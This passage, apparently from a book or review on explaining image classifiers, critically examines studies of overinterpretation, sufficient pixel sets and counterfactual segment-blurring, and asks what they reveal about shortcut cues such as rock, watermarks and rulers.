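Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) give better support for the strong reading in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They say that a classifier "overinterprets" a picture when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to people. Their main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. They masked each picture one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose loss lowered the classifier's score least, and ranked the pixels that lasted longest highest. For pictures with a score of at least 0.99, they then looked for the fewest top-ranked pixels that could reach 0.99 alone. For three convolutional networks, this averaged between 2.2% and 2.5% of the picture, or about two dozen pixels.

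In further tests, they kept only the top 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture and the top 10% in each ImageNet picture. As a control, they kept the same number of random pixels. They also trained new networks on only the selected pixels or only the random ones. The table gives the share of test pictures labelled correctly.

| Network and input | CIFAR-10, ResNet18, 5% kept | ImageNet, Inception v3, 10% kept |
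|---|---|---|
| Original, whole pictures | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Original, selected pixels | 94.8% | 73.9% |
| Original, random pixels | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| Retrained, selected pixels | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| Retrained, random pixels | 51.3% | 64.5% |

Four people who saw only the selected pixels of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 19.2% correct, compared with 10% for guessing. They averaged 68.2% with half the pixels visible. People label about 94% of the whole pictures correctly.

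A few scattered pixels can be enough for a confident and usually correct label, even when people can't make out the object. But a network that can label an image from those pixels may not depend on them when it sees the whole picture. Carter and colleagues also found that the selected pixels don't carry over between networks. Another ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting values, correctly labelled just 25.8% of the first one's selections. There are more than 10^80 ways to choose 5% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, so the selection may depend on peculiarities of one network, much as an adversarial perturbation does, even though every visible pixel keeps its original colour.

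Carter and colleagues argue from the retrained networks that the selected pixels carry real statistical patterns in the collections. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The original network selected the pixels to support its own predicted label, so the selection can pass that label on to the new network. Comparing different designs on CIFAR-10 makes this likely:

| Network that selected the pixels | ResNet20 retrained | ResNet18 retrained | VGG16 retrained |
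|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The accuracy of a network trained on a small share of the pixels depends almost entirely on which network selected them. ResNet20 classifies 92.5% of images correctly when trained on whole images, and 94.9% when trained on only the 5% of pixels selected by ResNet18, a more accurate network. Removing 95% of an image can't add information about the object, so the improvement probably comes from ResNet18's selection.

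The random pixels avoid this problem, and on ImageNet they did nearly as well as the selected ones after retraining. They did slightly better on top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the network's five highest-ranked labels (85.4% against 83.7%). But random pixels are spread over the whole picture, so together they form a coarse copy of it. A network that can learn from them doesn't need much detail, but it may still need more than a small region.

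On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of an image to reach a score of 0.90. These pixels were often near the border or outside the object. For a pizza they followed the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues see this as a serious warning about such networks. But the positions depend partly on the search. On CIFAR-10, ResNet20's pixels collected along the bottom edge because of the rule for breaking ties between equally unimportant pixels. When the researchers broke ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre.

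The evidence on newer networks is mixed. Carter and colleagues give one example from a vision transformer, and its set of pixels is similarly meaningless. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, the newer ConvNeXt-V2 and EVA networks need less of the picture than the older ResNets and Inceptions. But the paper also cites earlier tests in which the sets ReX found almost always lay inside or overlapped the area people had outlined as the object. ReX narrows down rectangles, while Carter and colleagues' ImageNet search discards 100 pixels at a time from anywhere in the picture, so the two may find different sufficient sets for the same network.

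Carter and colleagues found smaller sufficient sets for wrong labels than for correct ones and took this as a sign that overinterpretation harms accuracy, but all 15 networks in the later comparison had larger sets for wrong labels. The studies' different definitions may explain this. Carter and colleagues included only images above a chosen score and required the pixels to reach that score, while ReX only had to preserve the label. The studies also used different images and networks. Until someone applies both definitions to the same networks, a small sufficient set is an unreliable sign that a network has used the wrong evidence.

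### Controls for a single picture

Both sets of researchers compared their chosen pixels or patches with random ones. SEDC studies could do this with almost no extra computation, because the search begins by removing every segment alone. A segment that changes the label is special if it is the only one of 37 that does, but if 15 do, the label is fragile and the segment the search reports deserves little attention. Testing every pair of segments is also quick enough. Comparisons are fairest between regions of about the same area.

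A single random region isn't a fair control for the winner of a search. Suppose that blurring any segment has a 2% chance of changing the label for some reason unrelated to the evidence inside it. If the 37 chances are independent, at least one segment will do so in

1 − 0.98^37 = 53%

of pictures. A search would report a one-segment flipping set in about half the collection, while a single random segment would change the label in only one picture out of 50. The random control needs as many attempts as the search had.

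### Repetition across pictures

A cue that matters to the network should turn up in many pictures. Vermeire and colleagues ran SEDC-T on 100 random chihuahua pictures with "French bulldog" as the target, and the blurred segments were consistently around the muzzle and nose. When they reversed the test on a picture of a French bulldog, the search again led to the nose. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than a single picture that the network relies on the nose, at least to tell these two breeds apart. They judged the consistency by eye and didn't count how often each part appeared.

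Hinns and Martens counted which objects changed the label when blurred. In one experiment, they trained a convolutional network to recognise six actions, using a collection in which all the training pictures of climbing show natural rock. A separate segmentation network identified the objects to blur. Rock accounted for 46.2% of the label changes among the climbing pictures, followed by trees with 11.7% and dirt with 6.7%.

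They take this as clear evidence that the network uses rock as a shortcut, a pattern that works on the training pictures but not elsewhere. They may be right, but pictures of rock climbing contain a lot of rock, and the counts don't adjust for how often rock appears or how much of the picture it covers. There is also no control with random regions of the same area.

How often removing an object changes the label depends on whether the count includes pictures without that object. In one experiment, researchers added watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures in a collection of horses and zebras, then trained a network to tell the two apart. Removing the watermark changed the label in only 1.2% of all the pictures, less than removing trees (5.3%), grass (4.6%) or the sky (2.1%). But most pictures had no watermark. In those where the segmentation program found one, removing it changed the label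 24.5% of the time, more than for any other object in the table.

The method succeeded only narrowly, since removing banners, which nobody had planted, changed the label 23.8% of the time. Someone who didn't know about the watermarks would have little reason to single them out. The result also implies that a cue can matter even if removing it usually leaves the label unchanged. The watermark was planted only on horses, yet about three-quarters of the removals didn't change the label, perhaps because the horse itself still supported it.

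The same method also finds a much easier cue when there is one. Hinns and Martens gave each class of handwritten digit its own background colour and trained a network on these images. Changing the background to the next class's colour changed the label in every class. This edit adds evidence for another label as well as removing evidence for the original one, so it can't be compared directly with a blur.

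A test on ImageNet's rowing boats also can't show that a classifier relies on a small region. A generator replaced the water with grass, and ResNet-50 classified the edited images. The label changed for 68.8% of river segments and 71.5% of sea segments. Water probably supports the label "rowing boat", but grass supports other labels, and the generator had to replace a large area when the water filled much of the image. In one picture it also altered the faces of the people in the boat.

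### Testing without the suspected cue

If rock is the cue, a network should do worse on climbing pictures without rock. The collection of actions can be used to test this because its test pictures have different settings, such as indoor climbing walls. Hinns and Martens' network got 99.4% of the training pictures right but only 21.4% of the test pictures, when guessing among the six classes would get about 17%. With accuracy this low, the network may have memorised its training pictures, so the drop doesn't show that rock in particular was responsible. Changing only the rock in each picture would be a more precise test.

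Retraining without the cue shows whether a network can learn the task from other evidence, but the retrained network isn't the one we wanted to explain. For example, when Carter and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on selected pixels, it labelled 95% of the reduced test pictures correctly but only 21% of the whole ones.

Retraining can still show whether a remedy works. Carter and colleagues trained and tested networks on pictures with a random fifth of the pixels blanked. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary pictures but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on pictures with added noise, blur and other damage. The network also needed more pixels to reach a given score. Carter and colleagues suggest that the missing pixels disrupt misleading patterns. A simpler possibility is that training on damaged pictures prepares a network for other kinds of damage.

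The direct test for the revolvers would be to add training pictures that show the cylinder and count how many revolvers the classifier still labels as pencil sharpeners. There were only four such mistakes in 1,212 pictures, so measuring any improvement would take a much larger collection.

### When a small region is the right evidence

A label may rightly depend on one small region. A network has no basis for the label "50" once the digits on a speed-limit sign are covered, or for "combination lock" once the dial is covered. In such cases, a flipping set of one region is a sign that the network has learned the right distinction. A larger set could be worse if the extra regions were, for example, the pole or the sky behind the sign.

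The size of the region matters less than whether it has any bearing on the truth of the label. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that responded to rulers in the photographs, which dermatologists had placed there because they already suspected cancer. The rulers did predict the diagnosis in that collection, so testing on more pictures from the same source would not have exposed the problem. Bamboo beside a panda is a milder case. It is a sensible clue, but the label would still be correct if the panda were in a concrete enclosure.

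Showing people the edited picture can help tell these cases apart. People can't read the speed limit either when the digits are covered, but they see a beacon whether or not the clouds are blurred. Carter and colleagues made this kind of comparison for sufficient sets by asking people to label the selected pixels. Vermeire and colleagues leave user evaluation of their flipping sets to future work.
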